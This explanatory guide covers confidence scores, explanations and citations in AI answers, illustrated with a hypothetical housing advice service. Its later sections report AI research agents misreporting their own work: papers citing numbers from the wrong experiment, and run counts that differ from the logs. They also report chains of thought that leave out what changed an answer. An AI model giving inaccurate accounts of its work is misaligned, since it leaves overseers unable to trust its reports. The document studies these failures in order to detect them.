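Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor separation of right answers from wrong ones. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time, the supplier can mark them 70% instead. But relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't raise AUROC. A supplier who advertises "calibrated confidence" without reporting AUROC has therefore left out the figure that matters most for finding errors.

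Another common measure, the Brier score, can also hide poor discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total, while one at 25% adds only 0.06.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used it to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions were puzzles or calculations. Others were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about as well as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than the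 random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest models in the test, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model has better confidence scores.

You can compare models by their Brier scores when they all answer the same questions, but a low score alone is weak evidence that the confidence marks are useful. If the housing service marked every answer 96%, its Brier score would be 0.038, far better than any model's in that test, but the marks wouldn't help anyone find an error.

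### A flag on 200 answers

Suppose the housing service's system flags its 200 lowest-confidence answers each month, and these include 24 of the 40 wrong ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 176 | 200 | 12% |
| Not flagged | 16 | 784 | 800 | 2% |
| All answers | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

This signal is helpful because a flagged answer is six times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. Checking 50 flagged answers would find six errors on average, compared with two in a random sample of 50. Flagging 200 answers at random would catch only eight of the 40 errors.

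Yet 88% of the flagged answers are right. An adviser who rejects every flagged answer would discard more than seven right answers for each wrong one. She also can't assume that unflagged answers are right, because 16 of them are wrong. The flag's AUROC is 0.71, counting ties as half.

Even an informative signal flags many right answers when errors are rare. In the rheumatology test, GPT-6 Luna made only four errors in Spanish and four in English. A rule that flagged every answer with confidence below 90% caught three of the Spanish errors and all four English ones. But it flagged 37 answers in Spanish and 45 in English, at least ten right ones for each wrong one. Four errors are also too few to measure how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The more accurate a model is, the more answers you have to check to find enough errors for that.

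The housing service will have the same difficulty. If it finds 12 errors in six months of random checks and seven of them had a flag, the estimated catch rate is 58%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 81%. Planted errors don't help much because the service needs to know how well the signal flags the model's own mistakes. The service can get a first impression sooner by checking a random 25 flagged and 25 unflagged answers each month and comparing their error rates. It should record the signal when the system produces it, since someone who adds it later may already know which answers were wrong.

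### What typical signals can achieve

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. To lower the error rate among the remaining answers to 5%, the model has to withhold its least confident answers, including 52% of its correct ones.

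Of 1,000 answers, 750 would be right before the model withheld any. It would withhold 390 of those and deliver the other 360, along with about 19 wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and suspect that developers are often unwilling to accept it, which would explain why models still guess.

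The exact loss also depends on how the scores are distributed, which AUROC doesn't fully capture. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width and the AUROC were still 0.71, the model would have to withhold about 94% of its right answers to reach an error rate of 5%. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to plot the whole trade-off between errors and lost answers. A buyer can ask the supplier for the same plot, or at least one point on it, such as the error rate among the most confident half of the answers.

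The studies behind the range of 0.70 to 0.85 mostly tested older models such as GPT-4. Newer measurements vary more. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 108 medical questions each. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence both before and after they solved a problem. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options and return a probability.

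| Model and task | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medical questions | 0.92 | *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* |
| GPT-5-nano, the same questions | 0.64 | *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics, asked before solving | 0.50 | *Beyond Calibration* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics, asked after solving | 0.79 | *Beyond Calibration* |
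| Decision models, fixed options | 0.80 to 0.96 | *Confidence Is Not a Promise* |

Some of these signals are clearly better than the older range, but the best results come from tasks with a short list of possible answers, which a tenant's question doesn't have. Model size alone doesn't determine how good the signal is. The small, older GPT-4.1-nano reached 0.87 on the medical questions, well above GPT-5-nano. Claude's confidence was no more informative than a coin toss when it was asked before solving a problem, so a user who wants a percentage should request it after the answer.

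Calibration also changes from task to task, even for the same model. GPT-6 Luna was slightly underconfident on the rheumatology questions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested it on judging whether texts contained made-up or inconsistent statements, and there its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. On one type of error, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 55% and 95%. A threshold that works for one kind of question may therefore fail for another, so the housing service has to set its own threshold by testing the model on housing questions.

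Sometimes a model's stated confidence hardly varies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of models that search for answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more, but only 65% of the 20 answers it marked between 80% and 89% were right.

An answer can be wrong even when it has the highest confidence score. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that four of 728 Portuguese answers with 100% confidence were wrong. That error rate is low enough to justify skipping further checks for many purposes, but the vendor writes that such rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer".

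### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues doubt that models will ever perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, at least for rare facts. They propose the more modest aim of faithful uncertainty, where a model's wording matches its internal confidence. A model would say "I am confident" if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and "I am uncertain" if it might well give a conflicting one.

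Suppose a model has a calibrated confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers. If it withholds them all, users lose about 60 right answers. If it states them all as facts, users get about 40 errors with no warning. Under the proposal, it gives all 100 with a suitable hedge, and users decide which to check. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who earns trust by separating a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors a model states with confidence.

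They argue that faithfulness is feasible because a model's words need to match only its own probabilities, which are available to it in principle. Avoiding all errors would require its answers to match the world, about which it has only partial information. Always saying "perhaps" would not count as faithful, because it gives no information about any particular answer.

Yona and colleagues answer the objection that people prefer decisive answers by pointing out that a model can hedge only the doubtful date or line of code and leave the rest of the answer alone. Others hope that researchers will find a reliable signal inside models of whether a statement is true, which would make the compromise unnecessary. Yona and colleagues support the search but doubt that such a signal exists for every rare fact.

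A harder objection to answer is that a faithful model would still state some wrong answers with full confidence. If a model has learned an outdated notice period and repeats it every time, its wording faithfully reflects its real confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. But a tenant most needs a warning about these errors. Faithful uncertainty would help when the model is uncertain, so how useful it is depends on how many of a system's errors happen in those cases.

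Current models are also far from faithful. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use hedges consistently, even if not in the way people do. For each phrase, such as "I think", they computed how often repeated answers agreed with the sentences containing it. Different phrases reflected similar levels of confidence, and the confidence behind a given phrase changed between tasks. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a phrase differed from that of individual sentences containing it by 0.11 on the same kind of task and by 0.26 on a different kind. The models ranked phrases fairly consistently, but for several models much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. A user can perhaps learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it writes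 "probably" or "I think".

### When the model is confident and the system is wrong

In a system with a search tool, a model's confidence depends on the documents it received. If the housing service's search tool returns a repealed rule, the model may read it correctly and have good reason to be confident, but its answer will be out of date. Asking again doesn't help if the tool returns the same rule each time.

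*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a question about an Egyptian temple that honours the pharaoh Seti I. The search tool returned results about Ramesses II, whose temple stands next to it, and the model answered "Ramesses II" all five times it was asked. To see how common this is, Julka ran two kinds of search system on several sets of questions, asking each question five times. All five answers agreed in 59% of the errors from the system that searched ordinary text, and in 42% of those from the system that searched a network of linked facts. Bad retrieval caused only some of these unanimous errors, because a model can also repeat a wrong answer when it has the right documents. Checking for agreement could not have caught any of them, whatever the cause.

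These figures quantify the objection to faithful uncertainty. If a tenant-facing system behaved like Julka's text search, it would express complete confidence in more than half of its errors, and that would accurately reflect its internal confidence.

Julka recommends checking separately whether the answers agree, whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and whether the retrieved facts connect the question to it. Of the answers that passed all three checks, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But only 7.7% of answers passed all three, so out of 1,000 answers, 77 would pass and about six of those would be wrong.

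In the temple example, the second check gave a warning because the passages contradicted the answer. It would probably give no warning about an answer based on a repealed housing rule, and neither would any other checker that only compares an answer with the retrieved passages.

Mixed search results can also distort a model's confidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models either one correct passage or that passage plus two others. When the added passages contradicted the correct one, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same but predicted accuracy less well. When the added passages were merely irrelevant, confidence rose, apparently because the models had more text, though not better evidence. Larger current models may handle this better, but a service can easily test for it by adding irrelevant rules to a few questions and checking whether the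 confidence percentages rise.

The system can also be more reliable than the model's confidence suggests. Suppose the drafting model's confidence averages 92%, and 92% of its drafts are right. With the better of the two checkers compared earlier, which blocks 60% of wrong drafts, 96.5% of delivered answers are right. The model's average confidence then understates the accuracy of the answers the tenant receives. The checker may also remove mainly the errors in which the model had little confidence, which would make the remaining errors harder to spot by looking for low confidence.

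The percentage shown to users should come from checking answers the system has already delivered. Staff can group these answers by the model's score and show users the accuracy they found in each group. They need to repeat this whenever any part of the system changes. After an upgrade to the search tool, for instance, answers that the model scores at 80% may be right far more often than before.

### What people make of the signals

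People judge the accuracy of AI answers poorly when they have no confidence signal. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 participants answers and explanations from older models, including GPT-3.5, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates, based only on the text, reached 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

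Longer explanations raised the participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the models, participants' AUROC, a measure of how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure". The difference is too small to conclude that long explanations made participants worse at telling the two apart.

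Participants gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because most of them didn't know the subject. An adviser with a signal like this would still have to look things up, but she would know better when to do so.

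Kim and colleagues ran experiments in 2024 on hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hedges affected both trust and reliance, and that people's reactions depended heavily on the exact wording.

Confidence labels and percentages can also be misread. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, who all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took 85% as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. This reading is the riskiest because it leads users to stop checking when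 they should be using their own judgement.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% said the same about legal matters. Only 39 people said they never checked AI answers, and only 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the sources, and asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common methods. These habits are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they said.

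Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, some seriously. The wrong dose, for instance, started at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, participants rated right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63.

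Some screenshots also showed an indicator of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers with a high-confidence indicator were rated 3.77, and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62. This arbitrary indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. The type of indicator made only small differences, and it had no measurable effect on participants' trust in the chatbot once they learned whether the answer was right.

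Signals had much larger effects when people made a series of decisions. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, tested 184 people on 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels fitted the advice (high for right, low for wrong), but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People followed wrong advice more readily when it was labelled high confidence, and rejected right advice when it was labelled low confidence.

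Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but they tested discrimination on single answers. A calibrated system will sometimes be wrong about an answer it marks 90%, and this experiment would count each such case as miscalibrated. The labels fitted in eight cases, misled in seven and were medium in the other five. Overall, they were therefore almost useless, and the 20-point gain applies only to the puzzles where they happened to fit. Participants rated the advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful, which Fregosi and colleagues take as a hint that people can sense poor labels, but the accuracy figures suggest that they mostly can't.

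Differences between the two experiments may explain the gap between their results. Warren's participants saw a single label and rated a screenshot, with no decision to make. Fregosi's participants saw labels that changed from one puzzle to the next, and they worked on problems that most people get wrong alone. Housing advisers are closer to the second group, since they see many answers a day and have to act on them. The service should expect its flag to change what advisers do, so it should test the flag before advisers see it.

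### Wording the signal, and reading one at home

People interpret "85% confident" differently, so the service can print its measured error rate instead: "In our checks, 12 of 100 answers with this flag were wrong." This shows the adviser how large the risk is and keeps her from taking the flag as a verdict. For unflagged answers, the figure is 2 of 100. Warren and colleagues likewise suggest explaining what a score represents and where it comes from, but did not test whether this helps. If the doubt concerns one date, the flag should point to that date.

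Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no record of checks and usually no access to token probabilities. They can still ask it an important question two or three times, each time in a new conversation. If one answer gives a tenant 14 days to respond and another gives 21, at least one is wrong, and the user knows which detail to check. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because the chatbot may have found the same outdated page each time. The user can also ask for a percentage after the answer, but a single "95%" means little unless the same chatbot sometimes gives lower figures, such as 60%.

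## Use explanations and sources

The hypothetical housing service can use uncertainty signals to decide which answers to check first, but someone still has to check them. An explanation helps if it lets an adviser detect a wrong answer with less work than finding the right one herself. She can compare an answer with a quoted rule in a few minutes. A paragraph on why two months' notice is "generally required" may sound just as competent, but she would still have to look up the law to check it.

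The figure to watch is the cost of each error found, not the time spent on each answer. Suppose that looking up the law takes 20 minutes and catches every error, so that 50 checks take 1,000 minutes a month. Suppose also that comparing an answer with a quoted rule, its date and its scope catches 60% of errors, while reading a fluent explanation catches 5%. With invented but plausible times, the staff could use the same 1,000 minutes in these ways:

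| Method | Minutes per answer | Answers checked | Wrong answers among them | Errors found | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the law | 20 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 500 |
| Compare with the quoted rule | 4 | 250 | 10 | 6 | 167 |
| Read a fluent explanation | 2 | 500 | 20 | 1 | 1,000 |

Staff who read explanations get through half the month's answers and may well feel thorough, but they find the fewest errors. Comparing each answer with a quoted rule works best, if the rule comes with its date and the kind of tenancy it covers so that staff can also notice when it is the wrong rule. This quick comparison still misses 40% of errors, so the service needs full lookups to measure its error rate.

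Other fields have their own checkable explanations. A programmer can run a test on AI-written code, and a tenant can recount a deadline on a calendar if the answer gives the starting date and the number of days. A test is weaker evidence if the model that wrote the code also wrote the test, because the same misreading of the request can produce both wrong code and a test that the code passes.

### Why explanations failed in one study and worked in another

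In early studies, people made better decisions with explained AI advice than alone, but perhaps only because the explanations made them agree more often with a system that was usually right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better still in these studies. In one of them, people recognised deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. The improvement therefore doesn't show that people noticed bad explanations and rejected the advice that came with them, as researchers had long hoped they would.

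Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its advice and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the most influential words. For the law school questions, it was a short argument, and the researchers wrote one for the AI's wrong answers too.

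On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people did about 5% better with explanations when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to them.

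Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but their final answers were no more accurate, because suspecting that an answer was wrong didn't tell them which one was right.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. The researchers tested this with the kind of maze that Fok and Weld use as an example. In five studies, 731 participants had to find the real exit among four, with advice from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path to it. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

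On small and medium mazes, the path didn't clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the path accepted fewer wrong exits. The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following it took too much effort. In a small follow-up, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People were also more careful when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

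The two studies are mostly compatible. Bansal's participants needed about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for a law school question, so an explanation could save them little work. Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict no benefit there, just as they found none on small mazes. But the effort of checking doesn't by itself explain why explanations made Bansal's participants accept more wrong advice. The written directions in the maze had no such effect, probably because a list of turns doesn't persuade people the way a well-made argument does.

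The maze is also an unusually favourable case, because anyone could see what was wrong with each wrong path. An answer about housing may quote a real rule that doesn't apply to lodgers, and a lodger who reads it will see nothing wrong.

### Explanations, links and contradictions in chatbot answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links separately, using answers like those chatbots give. The 308 participants each saw eight two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered these questions correctly. A fictional chatbot got half the questions wrong, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

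| The answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When the AI gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation made people accept more of both. Adding links to sources instead made them accept more right answers and reduced their acceptance of wrong ones by ten percentage points. Most of that reduction disappeared when the AI gave both links and an explanation, which fits what Irons and colleagues found with document tools.

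These results would change for a system that is usually right. If the same acceptance rates held at an error rate of 4%, explanations would raise people's accuracy from 65% to 76%, and links only to 72%. But accepting every output would give 96%. A supplier can therefore truthfully report that explanations improve decisions even when they lead people to accept more errors.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Readers can spot a contradiction without an outside source, but most people missed or ignored it in texts of under 180 words, and they would probably miss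 more in a long report. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Experienced people can make better use of explanations. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 skilled players and 16 AI agents, many of them built on older models such as GPT-4.1. In one part of the game, a team answered a question, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Teams appropriately switched to the AI's answer 12% more often when its explanation cited specific clues from the question.

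That figure comes from tournaments where nobody assigned explanations at random. Agents that cited clues may have been better overall, or may have cited clues mainly on easier questions. Teams named an explanation as their reason for a decision in 4% of cases, and agreement between AI answers in 55%.

Gor and colleagues also examined which features of an explanation were associated with a right answer and which were associated with a team's choice. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent, as rated by a language model. Players were drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked high for both right answers and teams' choices. People can therefore trust an answer because of a quotation that doesn't support it, so it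 is important to check what the quotation refers to.

### Whether a citation exists, supports the claim and gets read

A program can easily check whether a source exists. The housing service can have its software confirm that each link opens and that each quoted sentence appears word for word in the collection of rules. This would catch invented statutes like those in the Polish exam answers. The check matters less for systems that actually search for their sources. When Kim and colleagues collected links from the search engine Perplexity, every link led to a real and relevant page.

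Checking that a source supports a claim is harder than checking that it exists. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Current systems may do better, but a real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this problem in papers by nine AI research agents that each worked on 15 open problems. They compared 211 reported results from 18 papers with the agents' own files and found no proper support for 53. Six of these were missing from the files, while the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported the comparison method's score of 0.9992 as its new method's score. Another reported a running time of 1.57 seconds as an overhead factor of 1.57.

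Here, a simple search for the number wrongly accepts about nine in ten of the unsupported claims. Similarly, software that searches a cited housing page for the words "two months" would wrongly accept that answer to a lodger's question if the page gives that period for tenants.

Readers have to open sources to check them, and many don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one every time links were available. When the chatbot was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Although the linked pages were mostly accurate, 63% of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer. Links also raised people's confidence in their answers, including the wrong ones.

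People read far more when the evidence is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on eight disputed claims. They could open two short documents next to each verdict, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. Among participants who got the verdict and its confidence but no explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that also got an explanation, so some people apparently read the explanation instead of the evidence. Participants accepted 36% of wrong verdicts on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

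The fact-checking study differed from Kim's experiment in more than placement. Its participants had only two documents to read, and they had to decide whether the AI was reliable enough. They all had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without it. It also found a new weakness in that some participants, who weren't shown the sources' names, took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

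Original data can serve as evidence too. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, an exploratory study, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 readers a data-based article with an AI checker, a chatbot, a table and a chart builder. Readers mainly used charts to test the AI's conclusions. They trusted the AI more when several tools agreed, but tools that use the same wrong dataset will also agree.

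All this suggests that the housing service should show the rule beside the answer, with its date and the kind of tenancy it covers, and hide any further explanation until someone opens it. Someone using a chatbot at home can ask for the exact sentence that settles the question, then open the source and read the surrounding paragraphs for exceptions. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, one participant first accepted a ChatGPT calculation as correct, then used sources in this way to find that it used the wrong size for a Go board.

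### What to do with claims a checker cannot confirm

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that confirms only those numbers it can trace with high confidence. It first finds every place where the number occurs in the agent's result files. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the label it has in the file. If $C$ is the set of words in the paper and $E$ the set in the file, the score is

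$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose the sentence has nine relevant words and the label has four. If they share three, there are ten different words in total and the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or 0.32. If they share only one, the score is 0.10, which is below the required 0.12.

The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than every decoy. This guards against coincidences in files so full of numbers that almost any value would match something.

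The program certified 85 of the 211 claims, and human annotators judged 78 of these, or 92%, to be properly supported (95% interval 84% to 97%). Certified claims were deliberately oversampled, and the program would certify only about 23% of all claims.

Annotators found that most of the claims the program did not certify had proper support, from 57% to 72% depending on the sample. Of 1,000 claims, the program would certify 230 and leave 770, of which roughly 440 to 550 would be supported. Rejecting all 770 would discard more supported claims than unsupported ones. The program often failed to certify a claim for harmless reasons, such as a sentence that listed several results at once or a file with uninformative labels. A person can usually settle such a case by opening the file, so uncertified claims should go to a person.

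A language model can help that person decide where to start. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators, and it recognised 95% of the supported claims, compared with 49% for the program. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the program accepted seven. Among claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, the model and the program both accepted 52, of which 51 had proper support. When only the model accepted a claim, it was right 80% of the time, which is good enough for sorting a queue but still leaves one in five of those claims wrong.

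A housing version could certify an answer when its notice period, kind of tenancy and date all match one rule. If it also certified 23% of answers, staff would still have time to check only 50 of the other 770. Certification shows that a number comes from the stated experiment, but the experiment itself may still be unsound.

Checking only the main claims can also make AI output look more reliable than it is. An AI judge that examined a few headline numbers per paper rated the agent based on Opus 5.5 almost as highly as the one based on OpenAI's Sol 5.6. The program, which tried to trace every number, certified 14% of the Opus agent's claims and 63% of the Sol agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the headline numbers were more reliable than the rest, but they haven't confirmed this.

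### What visible reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual computation, its plausibility to people, and its usefulness for their purpose. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence or hide why the model failed.

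Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, as evidence that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Those studies tested models that are now old, and the problem may be smaller or larger in current ones.

The housing service can run its own rough test by adding "my landlord thinks it's one month" to 20 questions whose correct answer is two months. If the model switches to one month but its reasoning cites only the law, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. Staff can also alter one step of the reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that step. Neither test is conclusive, and researchers are still working out how to measure faithfulness. Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing whether existing measures are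 reliable.

Agents' reports on finished work have a similar weakness, which can be seen by comparing the reports with the records. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, the agents' papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they described the code correctly. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. OpenAI's Astra 6 had no such failures, while six of the nine agents had failure rates between 56% and 84%. Although these were written reports rather than chains of thought, they show why a log is better evidence than a model's own account. If a housing answer includes the statement "I checked the current rules", the adviser should look at which document the search tool returned.

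Visible reasoning is still useful as an argument. If the model counts a deadline from the date on a letter when the law counts from the day it arrived, the adviser can spot the mistake whether or not that step produced the answer. Some participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study reported finding errors in the AI's logic this way. But reasoning without a visible mistake is only weak evidence that the answer is right, especially for a reader who doesn't know the subject. A longer explanation isn't stronger evidence, since in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them recognise errors.

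In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts verify outputs instead of relying on explanations added afterwards. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out or be unfaithful, because an explanation that captured everything the model computes would be the model itself. That is true, but an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the part a user needs. They also separate explaining from verifying too sharply for the housing service, which doesn't have the resources to verify every answer from scratch. An answer that quotes a rule takes less work to verify, even if the quotation reveals nothing about the model's computation.

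### What users need to know about the whole system

An explanation of one answer can't warn the user about something the system never considered. If the service last updated its rules on 1 March and the law changed in April, an answer in May may quote the March rule perfectly. A short note about the system can supply the missing warning:

> The rules were last updated on 1 March. About a quarter of the answers about lodgers that we checked were wrong. Staff have not read this answer.

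An adviser who knows about the April change now knows which answers to distrust. She can also use the sentence about lodgers before reading any explanations. If she checks a random 50 of the month's 100 lodger answers, she will find 12 or 13 errors on average, compared with two if she checks 50 answers from all topics. The last sentence of the note keeps tenants from assuming that a person has approved the answer.

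She still needs the quoted rule to tell which of the answers about lodgers are wrong. The service also has to revise the note whenever the system changes. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" never goes out of date, but it is nearly useless because it applies equally to every answer.

Bansal and colleagues tested only explanations of single answers, so their disappointing results don't count against notes like this one. But there is little direct evidence for such notes either. The closest comes from another part of the quiz tournaments, in which AI agents could answer for a team and wrong answers could lose the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of a game. They knew nothing about the agents at first and had to learn their weaknesses by watching them.

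Teams used this knowledge to mute agents up to 30% more on topics where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with the agents always active, and that these teams achieved 79% of the best possible gain. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, often after an agent had lost the team points. The ninth team muted its agents too much and missed out on good answers.

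A list of each agent's weak topics might have spared the teams some of these losses, but the tournaments didn't test one, and people may ignore a written warning about a weakness they would have learned from experience. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed, by subject, as the evidence accumulates. The housing service could test this by giving the note to half its advisers and comparing how many wrong lodger answers each group passes on. A private user can keep a similar record by noting the topic whenever a chatbot turns out to be wrong.

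## Decide what to accept, check or refuse

At the hypothetical housing service, about 12% of flagged answers and 2% of the others are wrong. Whether 2% is low enough depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the tenant, so the service needs a rule that accounts for the chance of an error, the harm it would do and the effort of checking.

### The acceptance threshold

Doctors have used such a rule since Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. A doctor who can't be certain of a diagnosis treats the patient if the disease is likely enough that the expected benefit of treatment exceeds the expected harm.

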